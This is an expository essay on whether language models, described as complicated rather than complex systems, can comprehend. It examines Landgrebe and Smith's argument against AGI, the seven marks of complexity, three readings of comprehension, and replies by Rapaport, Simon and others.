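# Can a machine learning system that is complicated but not complex ever comprehend?

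## What is claimed, and what do its terms mean?

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether a machine could understand anything. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made the question practical because they answer questions and converse on almost any subject. People who deny that these programs understand usually point to something the programs lack. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) lists the common complaints: language models calculate statistics instead of reasoning, handle syntax without meaning, have no model of the world and no intention to communicate, receive far less sensory information than a person does, and have no emotions or consciousness.

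Another doubt concerns the kind of system a language model is. People who raise it argue that a language model is complicated, meaning it has many parts that follow fixed rules, while a brain is complex, meaning its parts interact in ways that are hard to predict from the parts alone. They believe that only complex systems comprehend, and conclude that no language model ever will, however large. They can grant that engineers may add cameras or a better memory and still hold that the result would be complicated but not complex.

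In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith give the fullest argument of this type. They argue that nobody can model a complex system such as the brain well enough to reproduce its intelligence in software. Their conclusion concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as a person, so extending it to comprehension takes a further step. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) replies that they show at most that such a machine is impossible in practice with present mathematics.

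The plain argument has three premises: neural networks are merely complicated at every scale, brains are complex, and comprehension requires complexity. The conclusion that neural networks cannot comprehend needs only the first and third. The second is offered as evidence for the third. The brain is the one thing everybody agrees can comprehend, and it is complex, which suggests that comprehension may depend on complexity. But brains also weigh about a kilogram and a half, and nobody thinks comprehension requires that weight. The sceptic therefore needs to give a reason why complexity, of all the brain's properties, is the one that comprehension requires.

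### Complicated and complex

Amaral and Ottino (2004), in *Complex systems and networks*, use a Boeing 747-400 as their example of a complicated system. It has about three million parts, not counting fasteners. Each part has a definite job and follows rules that engineers understand. A defect in one critical part can stop the whole machine, so designers install backups of such parts. Without its crew, the aircraft can do very little to respond to unusual events.

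Amaral and Ottino classify the human brain as complex, along with stock markets, termite colonies and cities. The parts of these systems can change roles, and the rules they follow may change over time. They organize themselves without a director, and their interactions produce properties that the single parts do not have. Size does not determine whether a system is complex. A flock of migrating geese has far fewer members than a 747 has parts, yet it counts as complex because it adapts, with one bird leading the formation for a while before another takes its place.

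The contrast between "complicated" and "complex" comes from complexity science, the study of how collective behaviour arises from many interacting parts. The American mathematician Warren Weaver wrote of problems of "organized complexity" in 1948, and the Santa Fe Institute, which opened in 1984, was the field's first research centre. The South African philosopher Cilliers later observed in *Rules and Complex Systems* that one can take a jumbo jet apart and put it back together, but taking a complex system apart breaks the relationships that made it what it was. His 1998 book, in a passage that Spinuzzi (2022) quotes, lists computers and jumbo jets as complicated things.

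Even for early readers of the book, the fact that neural networks run on computers did not settle whether they are complicated or complex. Spurrett (1999) pointed out in a review that his ageing laptop, a merely complicated machine by the book's criteria, could run a neural network, which seemed to place a complex system inside a complicated one. The classification depends largely on whether "the system" means the chips, the program or the network that the program implements.

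### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Its basic unit, or artificial neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Freeborn (2026) explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that the most common choice for this function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a unit receives the numbers 2 and 3, with weights of 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1, the sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the unit outputs 0. If the second weight were +1 instead, the sum and the output would both be 5.

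Engineers arrange such units in layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. In symbols, layer *j* computes

x_j = σ(W_j x_{j−1} + b_j),

where x_{j−1} is the list of numbers coming in, W_j the table of weights, b_j the list of biases and σ the nonlinear function. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for instance, enters the network as a list of 784 numbers, and a first layer of 100 units would need 78,400 weights to process it. A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers to an output, with the weights held constant.

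Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start out as more or less random numbers, and training adjusts them. The training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the correct answer and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then applies backpropagation, a method that Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, trace to the chain rule of calculus, to work out how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Every weight *w* moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss *L*:

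new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. After very many repetitions the outputs tend to be right, at least on the training examples. Engineers then try the network on test data, examples that they kept back, because a network can do perfectly on its training examples simply by storing them.

A language model is a neural network whose basic training task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of a text that begins "The best pet is a", where "dog" and "cat" are both plausible continuations. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so it is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was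 one in a hundred. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

A training objective determines what a network has to achieve, but it reveals little about how the network achieves it. The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz therefore think many people are wrong to infer from the simplicity of the task that the mechanism is equally simple, a sort of enormous tally of which words tend to follow which.

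It also matters whether one means the training process or the finished model. During training, billions of weights change together. The right adjustment for each depends on the current values of the others, and no engineer assigns a role to any of them. This looks at least a little like the self-organization Amaral and Ottino describe. In the finished model, the weights stay fixed during a conversation, and only the text the model processes grows longer. Two forward passes on the same text give the same probabilities, apart from small rounding effects, and the variety in a chatbot's answers comes mostly from random choice among likely tokens.

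So the description "many parts, fixed rules" fits the finished model much better than it fits training. Even the finished model is only partly like an airliner, because Boeing's engineers know what each part of a plane is for. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in a network with billions of automatically tuned weights, it is hard to establish what any single weight is for or how the network as a whole reaches its decisions. Researchers call this the black-box problem.

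### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is a finite set of exact steps. For example, you can add long numbers on paper without using judgement at any step: you add the digits in the right-hand column, write down the last digit of the result, carry the rest, and repeat with the next column to the left.

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave this idea a precise form. A Turing machine consists of a tape of squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of current state and scanned symbol, the table specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Mathematicians generally accept that for any calculation a person could do by following exact steps, there is a Turing machine that can do it. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine whose table is on its tape.

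A forward pass is multiplication, addition and comparison with zero, so it is an algorithm, and so is the training procedure. Learning systems and rule-based programs both reduce to steps that a universal Turing machine could perform. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco conclude that one can therefore explain what both do without crediting either with any grasp of meaning. Conversely, *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (2024) describes a language model that simulates a Turing machine by treating the machine's successive configurations as words and generating each new one from the whole sequence so far.

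Hardly anyone disputes that a language model on an ordinary computer carries out an algorithm. Whether an algorithm could comprehend is a different question, and it is separate from the question about complexity. The philosopher John Searle's well-known objection to machine understanding, for example, would apply to any program, however complex. Calling a system algorithmic also doesn't establish that it is complicated in the sceptic's sense. As Spurrett remarks, a laptop can simulate a chaotic weather system. Every step of the simulation follows a rule, yet the simulation helps to show why real weather is unpredictable.

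### Three readings of comprehension

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls understanding a "protean concept", and much of the disagreement about machines comes from people using the word in different senses. Three of these senses matter for the argument from complexity.

Comprehension can be read as the ability to cope with new cases. *Understanding Understanding* takes this view, defining understanding of a subject in terms of answering questions across a given scope. Most interesting scopes are enormous, and many are infinite, so no examiner can ask every question. A good explanation helps because it in effect answers many similar questions at once. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, gives a narrower account of the same general type, in which a person grasps a property to the extent that they can recognize instances of it.

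A pure ability reading seems too generous. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that only looks up replies in a gigantic table of inputs and suitable outputs. With a large enough table, it would pass any test of finite length. Most people feel that such a machine understands nothing, and the natural explanation is that it has the wrong internal structure.

This motivates a second reading, on which comprehension requires an internal model of how things depend on one another. In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén says that one understands a phenomenon if one grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the network of dependence relations it belongs to, and that one understands it better the more accurate and comprehensive the model is. Freeborn adapts the idea to machines, requiring an internal model that tracks real regularities in its subject, has a stable connection to that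 subject, and allows the system to derive predictions.

Freeborn's astronomical example brings out the difference from mere storage of facts. Tycho Brahe had excellent records of where Mars had been and could project its position a short way ahead. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and on Freeborn's account he understood more. There is a way to make this exact. Let L(D) be the length of a plain listing of the data, L(H) the length of a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the length of whatever one must still specify about the data once one has the hypothesis. The hypothesis achieves real compression only if

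L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

A system that memorizes never satisfies this, because its store grows as fast as the data. Compression alone is not enough, because a network that identifies animals by the scenery behind them has compressed its training pictures very well but captured the wrong regularity. Freeborn also requires the regularity to hold when the data change. He treats understanding as a matter of degree, with many real systems mixing memorized fragments and genuine structure.

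Dellsén's definition uses the word "grasps", which raises the question of what grasping a model adds to having one. Bourget, in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, compares two answers. One explains grasping by inferential role, roughly the conclusions that a thought leads its owner to draw. The other, which he defends, explains it by phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of mental life. His view has some support, since a person can know for years that children are starving, and reason correctly from the fact, before she one day feels how terrible it is. On this third reading, comprehension is a conscious grasp, and a system without conscious experience comprehends nothing, whatever it can do and whatever models it contains.

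We can see how much the choice matters by asking a student, a pocket calculator and a language model why a stone arch bridge stands. Roughly, it stands because the stones press against one another, the curve carries the load sideways as well as down, and the abutments at either end push back. For an evenly loaded parabolic arch, the sideways thrust is *H* = *wL*²/8*r*, where *w* is the load per metre, *L* the span and *r* the height of the arch. With a load of 10 kilonewtons per metre, a span of 20 metres and a height of 5 metres, the thrust is 100 kilonewtons.

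The calculator fails on all three readings. It will return 100 once somebody enters the figures, but it would return the same number if the figures were prices. It cannot answer "why", and nothing in it represents a bridge.

If the student has only memorized the explanation, he won't be able to say what happens when the builder makes the arch flatter. Halving the height doubles the thrust, so the abutments must be stronger. A student who can work this out from how thrust depends on height has the ability and very probably the internal model. He may still complain that it has not clicked. On the conscious-grasp reading, he would then be right that he does not yet understand, although his exam results would never show it.

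A current language model will most likely give a good explanation and deal correctly with the flatter arch. On the ability reading, it comprehends arches to the extent that its answers stay correct when the question is changed further. On the internal-model reading, its answers alone cannot show whether it comprehends, because the network might be recombining sentences from engineering textbooks or might have internal states that vary with span, height and thrust as the real quantities do. Researchers have to examine the network's internals to find out which. On the conscious-grasp reading, even a complete account of those internals would not be enough without a theory of which systems have experiences.

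The premise that comprehension requires complexity is hardest to defend if comprehension means an ability, since a merely complicated system that coped with new cases as well as people do would refute it. It is easiest to defend if comprehension means conscious grasp, because the only uncontroversial examples of conscious things are people and other animals, all of which are complex. Even then, the sceptic needs a separate argument linking complexity to experience.

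The main philosophical opposition to the premise comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its connections with other states. On this view, what the state is made of does not matter in itself, so a network would understand if its internal states played the roles that understanding plays in a person. Functionalists may well doubt that any present language model meets this condition. They can also accept that networks are complicated and brains complex, but would then ask which of the roles involved in comprehension only a complex system could fill.

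## How does the argument from complex systems run?

Landgrebe and Smith set out their argument in the foreword to the first edition of the book and give each step a label. Slightly shortened, it runs:

- A1. To build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), engineers would need technology at least as intelligent as people.
- A2. The only way to get such technology is to write a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
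- B1. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, one needs a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
- B2. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4. So nobody can emulate it in software.
- C. So AGI is impossible.

B4 follows from B1, B2 and B3, and C follows from A1, A2 and B4. Anyone who rejects C therefore has to reject a premise.

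Comprehension does not appear in any of the steps, but it is part of the book's idea of intelligence. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, explains that Landgrebe and Smith recognize two forms of intelligence. Animals and people share primal intelligence, the ability to adapt to new situations. Only people have objectifying intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith take their definition of it from the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, and it includes comprehending complex ideas. But C does not rule out all comprehension. A machine could fall well short of general human intelligence and still comprehend some subjects, as a child does.

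The argument depends heavily on A2, which excludes every machine that might reach human-level intelligence by some other design. Landgrebe and Smith consider several such designs and reject them. Among their critics, Rapaport thinks an imperfect emulation might be good enough, and Schulz and Hastings suggest that engineers could build artefacts that evolve. Landgrebe and Smith also apply their conclusion well below the human level. In the book, they deny that anyone can engineer the general intelligence of a crow, and in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), they deny it even for bees.

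Landgrebe and Smith use "impossible" to mean mathematically impossible, which is stronger than being beyond present technology. One of their examples is the halting problem, the task of writing a program that can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Mathematicians have proved that no such program exists. The support for B2, by contrast, is mostly a survey of existing modelling methods, all of which Landgrebe and Smith find inadequate, and a judgement that nothing better is in prospect. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and think overcoming the obstacle would take a bigger mathematical advance than Newton's and Leibniz's invention of calculus.

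In 2021, Landgrebe and Smith allowed that suitable methods might come if mathematics and physics changed fundamentally. But in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they write that they do not think the human mind is capable of creating them.

### What the model would have to do

B1 depends on how good a model has to be. Landgrebe and Smith ask for an "adequate and synoptic" one. By the definitions Simon quotes, a model is synoptic if engineers can use it to build or emulate a system or one of its components, and adequate if it does so well enough to meet a stated set of requirements. An adequate model can therefore be approximate. For example, the basic Newtonian model of the Earth's orbit leaves out the slight pull of the other planets, but it is accurate enough for most purposes.

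The demand is hard to meet because it requires prediction. Anyone can describe a parrot's foraging in plain English, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that predicting what the parrot will do next requires a mathematical model of the causes of its behaviour. A program is a mathematical model in a form that a computer can run, so without a predictive model there is nothing to program.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so their argument does not assume that the brain contains anything non-physical. They claim that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions needed to compute the brain's behaviour, not that the behaviour would be uncomputable if we knew the equations. A full quantum-mechanical simulation of one brain would require the initial state of about 10²⁶ particles and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They add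 that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and would not predict an open environment. But a person's life is also only one course of events, so a machine that reproduced it would presumably be as intelligent as that person.

Biology gives B2 some support. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all their connections, yet Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) points out that they still could not model the worm's behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith mention experiments on conditioning in honey bees, where no exact model holds across laboratories even with the same set-up. They also point out that the standard neuroscience textbook has 1,696 pages and almost no mathematics. These facts show how far biologists are from a predictive model of a brain, but the claim that they will never have one rests on the marks of complexity.

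### The seven marks

Landgrebe and Smith call a system a logic system if it has none of the seven marks and people can predict its behaviour using logic and mathematics. They count every technical device as a logic system as far as its main function goes. A logic system's phase space, the set of all states it could be in, stays fixed. A phase space has one dimension for each variable that describes the system, so a pendulum's has two, one for its angle and one for its speed.

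Evolutionary change alters the phase space itself. The system's boundaries move, old parts disappear, and new kinds of part or interaction arise. When a child learns to walk, swim or play tag, her behaviour gains new dimensions. An equation written for the old variables does not include the new ones, so its predictions can suddenly go badly wrong.

The next mark is element-dependent interaction, which means that what happens depends on which kinds of element meet. In a living cell, for example, an enzyme called a kinase takes a phosphate group from the molecule ATP and attaches it to a protein, and each of the three has its own role. But in Newton's theory of gravity, any two bodies attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The formula is the same for a planet and a pebble. Element-dependent interaction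 also covers the changes of role that Amaral and Ottino describe.

Physicists can predict the planets' movements so well partly because gravity is practically the only force they need to consider. In a complex system, several of the four basic forces of physics (gravity, electromagnetism, and the strong and weak nuclear forces) matter at once. Landgrebe and Smith call this force overlay. For example, when a person stands up, gravity pulls blood into her legs while electromagnetic forces drive the chemistry of the nerves and muscles that push it back.

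Non-ergodicity takes longer to explain, and Landgrebe and Smith now treat it as the formal core of their argument. A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases together. For a quantity X that varies with time t, this means

lim_{T→∞} (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X],

where the left side is the average over time in a single case and E[X] is the average over all cases. In a bottle of water at rest, each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so watching one molecule for long enough would reveal the same distribution as a snapshot of them all. According to Landgrebe and Smith, this stops being true if someone heats or shakes the bottle.

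They also use a gamble described by Ole Peters, who works on ergodicity in economics. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so a player's expected wealth grows by 5% per round. But a player who has as many good rounds as bad ones gets a factor of √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%. Suppose four people each start with $100 and play two rounds, and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences of results. They end up with $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average wealth has risen to $110.25, but three of the four have lost money.

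The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple example does not generalize to real complex systems, which lack regular patterns. A school playground is a better example of what they mean, because patterns form among the children but can change at any moment for many reasons. The lack of a stable pattern, rather than non-ergodicity, therefore seems to prevent modelling, since a process can be non-ergodic in the formal sense and still have a stable pattern.

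A driven system has an outside source of energy and does not generally settle into equilibrium. A cup of tea cools to room temperature and stays there, whereas an animal keeps eating and moving. The mathematics that works for the cooled tea relies on equilibrium, so it does not carry over to the animal.

Context dependence means that a system's parts and their interactions change with its surroundings. For example, an animal species that can live in several environments behaves differently in each. The boundary between a system and its environment can also shift, as when food becomes part of a body. A car, by contrast, works the same way anywhere with gravity, oxygen and fairly even ground. Landgrebe and Smith say the solar system would also behave just as it does now if it were a few light weeks closer to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system.

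Finally, in deterministic chaos, a system follows exact rules, but tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. An error that doubles every day is about a thousand times as large after ten days and a million times as large after twenty. Chaos does not always prevent useful prediction. Simon observes that systems of three or more bodies moving under gravity can be chaotic, yet NASA landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples home. NASA cannot, however, predict the weather a month ahead.

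Simon takes the argument to concern systems with all seven marks, which organisms have. But in a 2024 reply to their critics, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that a single mark is enough to make a system complex. Their example was a nuclear reactor, which is a logic system in normal operation and becomes a complex system when it gets out of control. In their 2021 paper, they described a steam engine as a logic system when one considers the work of its pistons and a complex system when one considers the energy lost in its boiler. So the same machine can change from one class to the other, or belong to both, depending on which behaviour one considers.

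If one mark is enough to make a system complex, complex systems are everywhere. In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and all of inanimate nature among them. The weather and a runaway reactor are complex in this sense but comprehend nothing, so complexity is not sufficient for comprehension. The argument from A1 to C uses it only as an obstacle to modelling. The one-mark rule also makes B2 harder to defend, because Peters's gamble has one of the marks and anyone can model it. B2 is much more plausible for organisms, which have all seven marks.

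### Why training does not remove the obstacle

Nobody wrote down equations for English before training a language model, so one might expect machine learning to get round B2. Landgrebe and Smith's answer concerns the data. Training minimizes the average loss over n examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the network, xᵢ an input, yᵢ the correct output for it and ℓ the loss. What engineers care about is R(f), the average loss over all the cases the network will meet in use. If the examples and the later cases come from the same fixed distribution, like balls from the same urn, then with enough examples R̂(f) is a good guide to R(f). Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic, so what people will say and do tomorrow does not come from the distribution that produced yesterday's records. A low error in training and testing would then guarantee nothing about the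 future.

Smith explained this less formally at a seminar at the Swiss university USI. According to USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence*, he said that a training set must vary about as much as the data the system will later process, and that nobody can create such a set for the human mind or for language. The pair's favourite example is conversation. If there are 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, there are a trillion possible four-turn conversations, and any collection of recorded conversations is a tiny sample of them.

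This argument shows less than it may seem to, because a network may cope with new cases even if nothing guarantees that it will. A child faces just as many possible conversations, hears a tiny sample of them, and still learns to converse. Landgrebe and Smith would say that the child can respond adequately to a new situation without preparation, which they call intelligence, and that a network fitted to data cannot. But that is a claim about what networks can do, and people can test it.

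Some defenders of neural networks appeal to the universal approximation theorem. Under this theorem, a network with one large enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a closed and bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith respond that training may never find suitable weights, even if they exist. The theorem also applies only if there is a fixed function to approximate, and they doubt that an open, changing system provides one.

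### Language models as long equations

Landgrebe and Smith classify neural networks as logic systems because, they argue, each one runs on a computer and so must be identical to some algorithm. Their example in 2021 was OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they describe a language model as applying a "gigantically long equation" to its input. The equation's parameters are the network's weights, which are fixed once training ends.

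In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith explicitly distinguished complicated from complex systems. They called a neural translation program complicated, since it has hundreds of millions of parameters, but not complex in the thermodynamic sense, and said that ChatGPT is very much like it in this respect. More parameters would make the equation longer but would not change what kind of thing it is. However, they inferred that a network is a logic system mainly from the fact that it is an algorithm, and did not check that it lacks each of the seven marks.

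Landgrebe and Smith also argue in the book that, because every program a computer can run combines a few basic functions, a program can only ever model a logic system, even when people use it to approximate a complex system. Simon objects that they confuse a model with the thing it models.

Landgrebe and Smith call language models partial models of a complex system, and do not regard them as useless. They compare them to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather. They say a language model's output can be very convincing when the question resembles the training text, and gets worse when the training text contains little like it. They explain hallucinations this way, including invented journal articles and Swiss valleys.

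In the second edition of the book, from 2025, Landgrebe and Smith keep their core argument and apply it to large language models such as ChatGPT. They add a chapter on the status of physics, arguing that modern physics supplies only very incomplete models of nature and so does not support the idea that a universal computer could simulate any physical system. They also add a discussion of practical intelligence, which they describe as a capability that works below the level of consciousness and dominates human behaviour. Balancing on a bicycle is a plausible example. They think nobody could ever supply training data for this kind of intelligence. If they are right, a language model would lack it even after training on everything people have written.

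### The reply to Søgaard

*Why machines do not understand* deals with comprehension directly, in reply to the computer scientist Anders Søgaard. He had argued that language models already have one kind of semantics, based on inferences between words and sentences, and that with sensors they could also learn what words refer to.

Landgrebe and Smith begin with human speakers, who arrange words as they do because they mean something by them. When someone writes a sentence down, it loses its immediate connection with the speaker's intention, and the arrangement of the words is the only trace left. A network trained on a huge number of such arrangements comes to encode which words tend to go together, including which are near-synonyms and which are names of trees. For Landgrebe and Smith, all of this is syntax, and the text regains its meaning when a human reader interprets it.

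They therefore think Søgaard has only renamed syntax. It is as if someone defined flying as moving in the air, then claimed to fly by jumping up and down. They also point out that nobody thinks a theorem prover, a program that derives logical consequences mechanically, understands its formulas.

Landgrebe and Smith base this on Searle's idea that what a computer does has meaning only for the people who observe it. They use the example of a dollar bill. Without observers, the piece of paper would still exist, but it would not be money. Consciousness is different, because a person does not become conscious by being treated as conscious. So treating a machine as conscious, for however long, does not make it conscious.

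Landgrebe and Smith give too little support for the step from "trace" to "only syntax". A trace can contain a lot of information about what left it. A hunter can tell from footprints which animal passed and how fast it was going. If the arrangement of words in billions of sentences contains a lot of information about the world, a network fitted to them might recover some of it. Landgrebe and Smith insist that the patterns inside the network are patterns among meaningless symbols, but Søgaard disputes exactly this.

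Landgrebe and Smith also object to the machine Søgaard imagined, which learns what words refer to with the help of a radio and a camera. They say such a machine would need a will, and therefore consciousness, to be motivated to understand the world. They maintain that machines will never have either, because nobody can model will or consciousness mathematically and computers can emulate only what people can model. Here they rely on B1 and B2 again.

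### Two reasons to deny comprehension

Landgrebe and Smith give two different reasons for thinking that machines will not comprehend. One is that nobody can emulate the brain. The other is that a logic system is not the kind of thing that can understand, because its symbols have meaning only for observers.

The inability to emulate brains rules out comprehension in machines only if comprehension requires emulating a brain. Engineers did not build language models by modelling the brain, so we can infer little about these models from the difficulty of modelling it unless that premise is true. The argument about observers doesn't need this premise, and would apply even to a language model that answered every question as well as a person does.

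If neuroscientists produced an adequate model of a human brain and ran it on a computer, B2 would be false, and Landgrebe and Smith would lose their reason for saying that machines cannot have a will. The argument about observers would be unaffected, since the computer would still be processing symbols. The same would hold if researchers found several of the seven marks in a language model, which would then no longer count as a logic system.

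The argument from modelling and training data matters most if comprehension means an ability, and the argument about observers matters most if it means conscious grasp. If comprehension means having an internal model, neither argument is enough to show that a network can't comprehend. A network could have an accurate model of arches or planets even if nobody can model a brain, and its internal states could track the load on an arch even though people interpret its output.

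## Does failure to model the brain rule out machine understanding?

In 2024 the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* published a collection of papers on Landgrebe and Smith's book, with their reply to each contributor. Hastings (2024) explains in her introduction, *In Our Own Image*, that one contributor, Martinelli, broadly agrees with the book. He adds his own argument that an organism deals with particular things, while an AI system has contact with the world only through general, averaged data.

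Three of the papers dispute different steps in the argument from A1 to C. Rapaport doubts both that the brain is impossible to model and that intelligence requires modelling it. Simon, in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, grants for the sake of argument that some complex systems are impossible to model, but denies that this shows brains are not computers. Schulz and Hastings, in *What is a machine?*, deny that people can make only what they can fully design and predict.

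### Impossible, or only unknown?

"Nobody can model a complex system" could mean that no known mathematics can model one, or that no possible mathematics could. Rapaport calls these claims the Epistemic Cannot and the Logical Cannot. Landgrebe and Smith need the Logical Cannot because they compare their result to the halting problem, which mathematicians have proved no program can solve. Suppose a program H could determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A programmer could then write a program that applies H to its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong about that program. Rapaport finds no argument of this kind in their book.

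Rapaport finds plenty of evidence for the Epistemic Cannot in Landgrebe and Smith's survey of modelling methods. They also cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg against the prospect of a big enough revolution in mathematics. But Rapaport suspects that the survey misses even some existing methods. The book lists three types of logic that computers can handle, and he names three more, including relevance logic, which AI researchers at his and Smith's university have worked on for decades.

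Landgrebe and Smith reply that the limit comes from human mathematical skill, which they think almost certainly has a biological basis. They say this skill extends only to describing and predicting regularities, and complex systems are irregular. This hypothesis about human psychology needs its own evidence. Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. Mathematicians also describe some kinds of irregularity very well. For example, they can predict roughly how many heads will come up in a million coin tosses, even though they can't predict the next toss. So Landgrebe and Smith must mean irregularity that lacks even stable statistics, and they have not proved that the brain activity involved in thinking is irregular in that way.

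The two sides also disagree about a textbook, *Introduction to the Theory of Complex Systems* (2018), by Stefan Thurner, Peter Klimek and Rudolf Hanel. Landgrebe and Smith cite it to support their claim that no model of a complex system predicts reliably enough for use in technology. Rapaport points out that Thurner and his co-authors reject the view that complex systems are incomprehensible, and write that they "are algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith answer that the textbook uses the word in a special sense, to contrast such systems with the "analytic" parts of physics, and that the algorithms it refers to run in nature, not in computers.

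The contrast is roughly between a formula and a recipe. Savings at 5% interest follow the formula M(t) = M(0) × 1.05ᵗ, so one can calculate the balance in year 30 without working out the previous 29. In an algorithmic process, each step can change what happens at the next, so one has to go through them all. Landgrebe and Smith are probably right about the sense of the word. But they also say that these natural processes follow laws and that people are just unable to work them out. If somebody did, a computer would be well suited to following them step by step. So they have answered Rapaport's quotation, but they haven't turned the Epistemic Cannot into a Logical one.

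### Simulation, emulation and imperfect models

Rapaport's main objection to A2 depends on a distinction between simulating and emulating. Suppose that what an agent does amounts to computing a function f. A second agent simulates the first if it produces f(x) for each input x, by any method. It emulates the first if it also goes through the same steps, perhaps even storing the data in the same form. For example, one program might multiply 6 by 7 by adding up six sevens, and another by looking up the answer in a table. These programs simulate but do not emulate each other. Rapaport thinks of simulation and emulation as ends of a spectrum, so systems can also share the main stages of a process and differ in the details.

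A2 requires emulating the brain, but Rapaport sees AI as the attempt to find out how much of cognition is computable, and simulation is enough for that. He also asks whose brain engineers should emulate, since there is no generic one. Human intelligence covers a range, he argues, and a machine only has to fall within it. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that people cannot reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

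Simulation alone would satisfy someone who thinks comprehension is an ability, but not someone who thinks it requires an internal model, because Block's lookup table simulates a speaker and most people feel that it understands nothing. The second person would require a machine somewhere between the two ends of Rapaport's spectrum. To comprehend arches, the machine would need internal states that depend on one another as span, height and thrust do. It would not need to copy anyone's neurons, since two engineers who both understand arches surely differ in which of their cells are active when they think about them.

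Rapaport also complains that Landgrebe and Smith want the model to be too good. They call inexact predictions "insufficient" for an AGI that is to replace people in complex tasks, and they demand that self-driving cars have the reliability of mathematical proof, which human drivers do not have. Rapaport would count serious accidents instead, and he expects that good self-driving cars might have fewer of the usual human accidents but some new kinds. He also thinks a useful model has to leave things out. A balloonist needs to know about the gas as a whole, and information about each atom would only be a distraction.

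Landgrebe and Smith reply to Rapaport that their argument does not depend on perfection. They say nobody understands how even a foraging parrot deals with a new situation, so nobody knows how to emulate intelligence even approximately. Rapaport had also asked what turbulence, one of their book's examples of a process that cannot be modelled, has to do with cognition. They answer that the blood vessels supplying the neurons are full of turbulence, and that electric currents spread through the brain in patterns resembling it.

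Landgrebe and Smith are right about their own definition, since an "adequate" model only has to meet a stated set of requirements. But their argument then depends on what the requirements for intelligence are. Their claim that no level of exactness is available is also hard to reconcile with their comparison of language models to weather forecasts, which are inexact but often good enough. Blood vessels deliver oxygen, and a computer gets its energy from a power supply, so turbulence in the arteries would matter to A2 only if it contributed something to thinking besides keeping the cells alive. The electric currents are a better example, but Landgrebe and Smith would still have to show that thinking depends on the turbulent part of the pattern.

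### The Coping Argument

Simon reconstructs two arguments from Landgrebe and Smith's work. Both conclude that the brain is not a computer, meaning that human-level intelligence is not explainable by computations in the brain. He traces one of them, the Coping Argument, to an article they published in 2021. Slightly shortened, it runs:

- Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computational model.
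- People cope.
- If brains were computers, people could cope only by having adequate and synoptic models of some of these systems.
- So brains are not computers.

In a review for Philosophie.ch (2023), Simon argued that AI systems are data models, and that data models of a constantly changing world are too approximate for long-term prediction. On this view, AI systems could never cope as people do.

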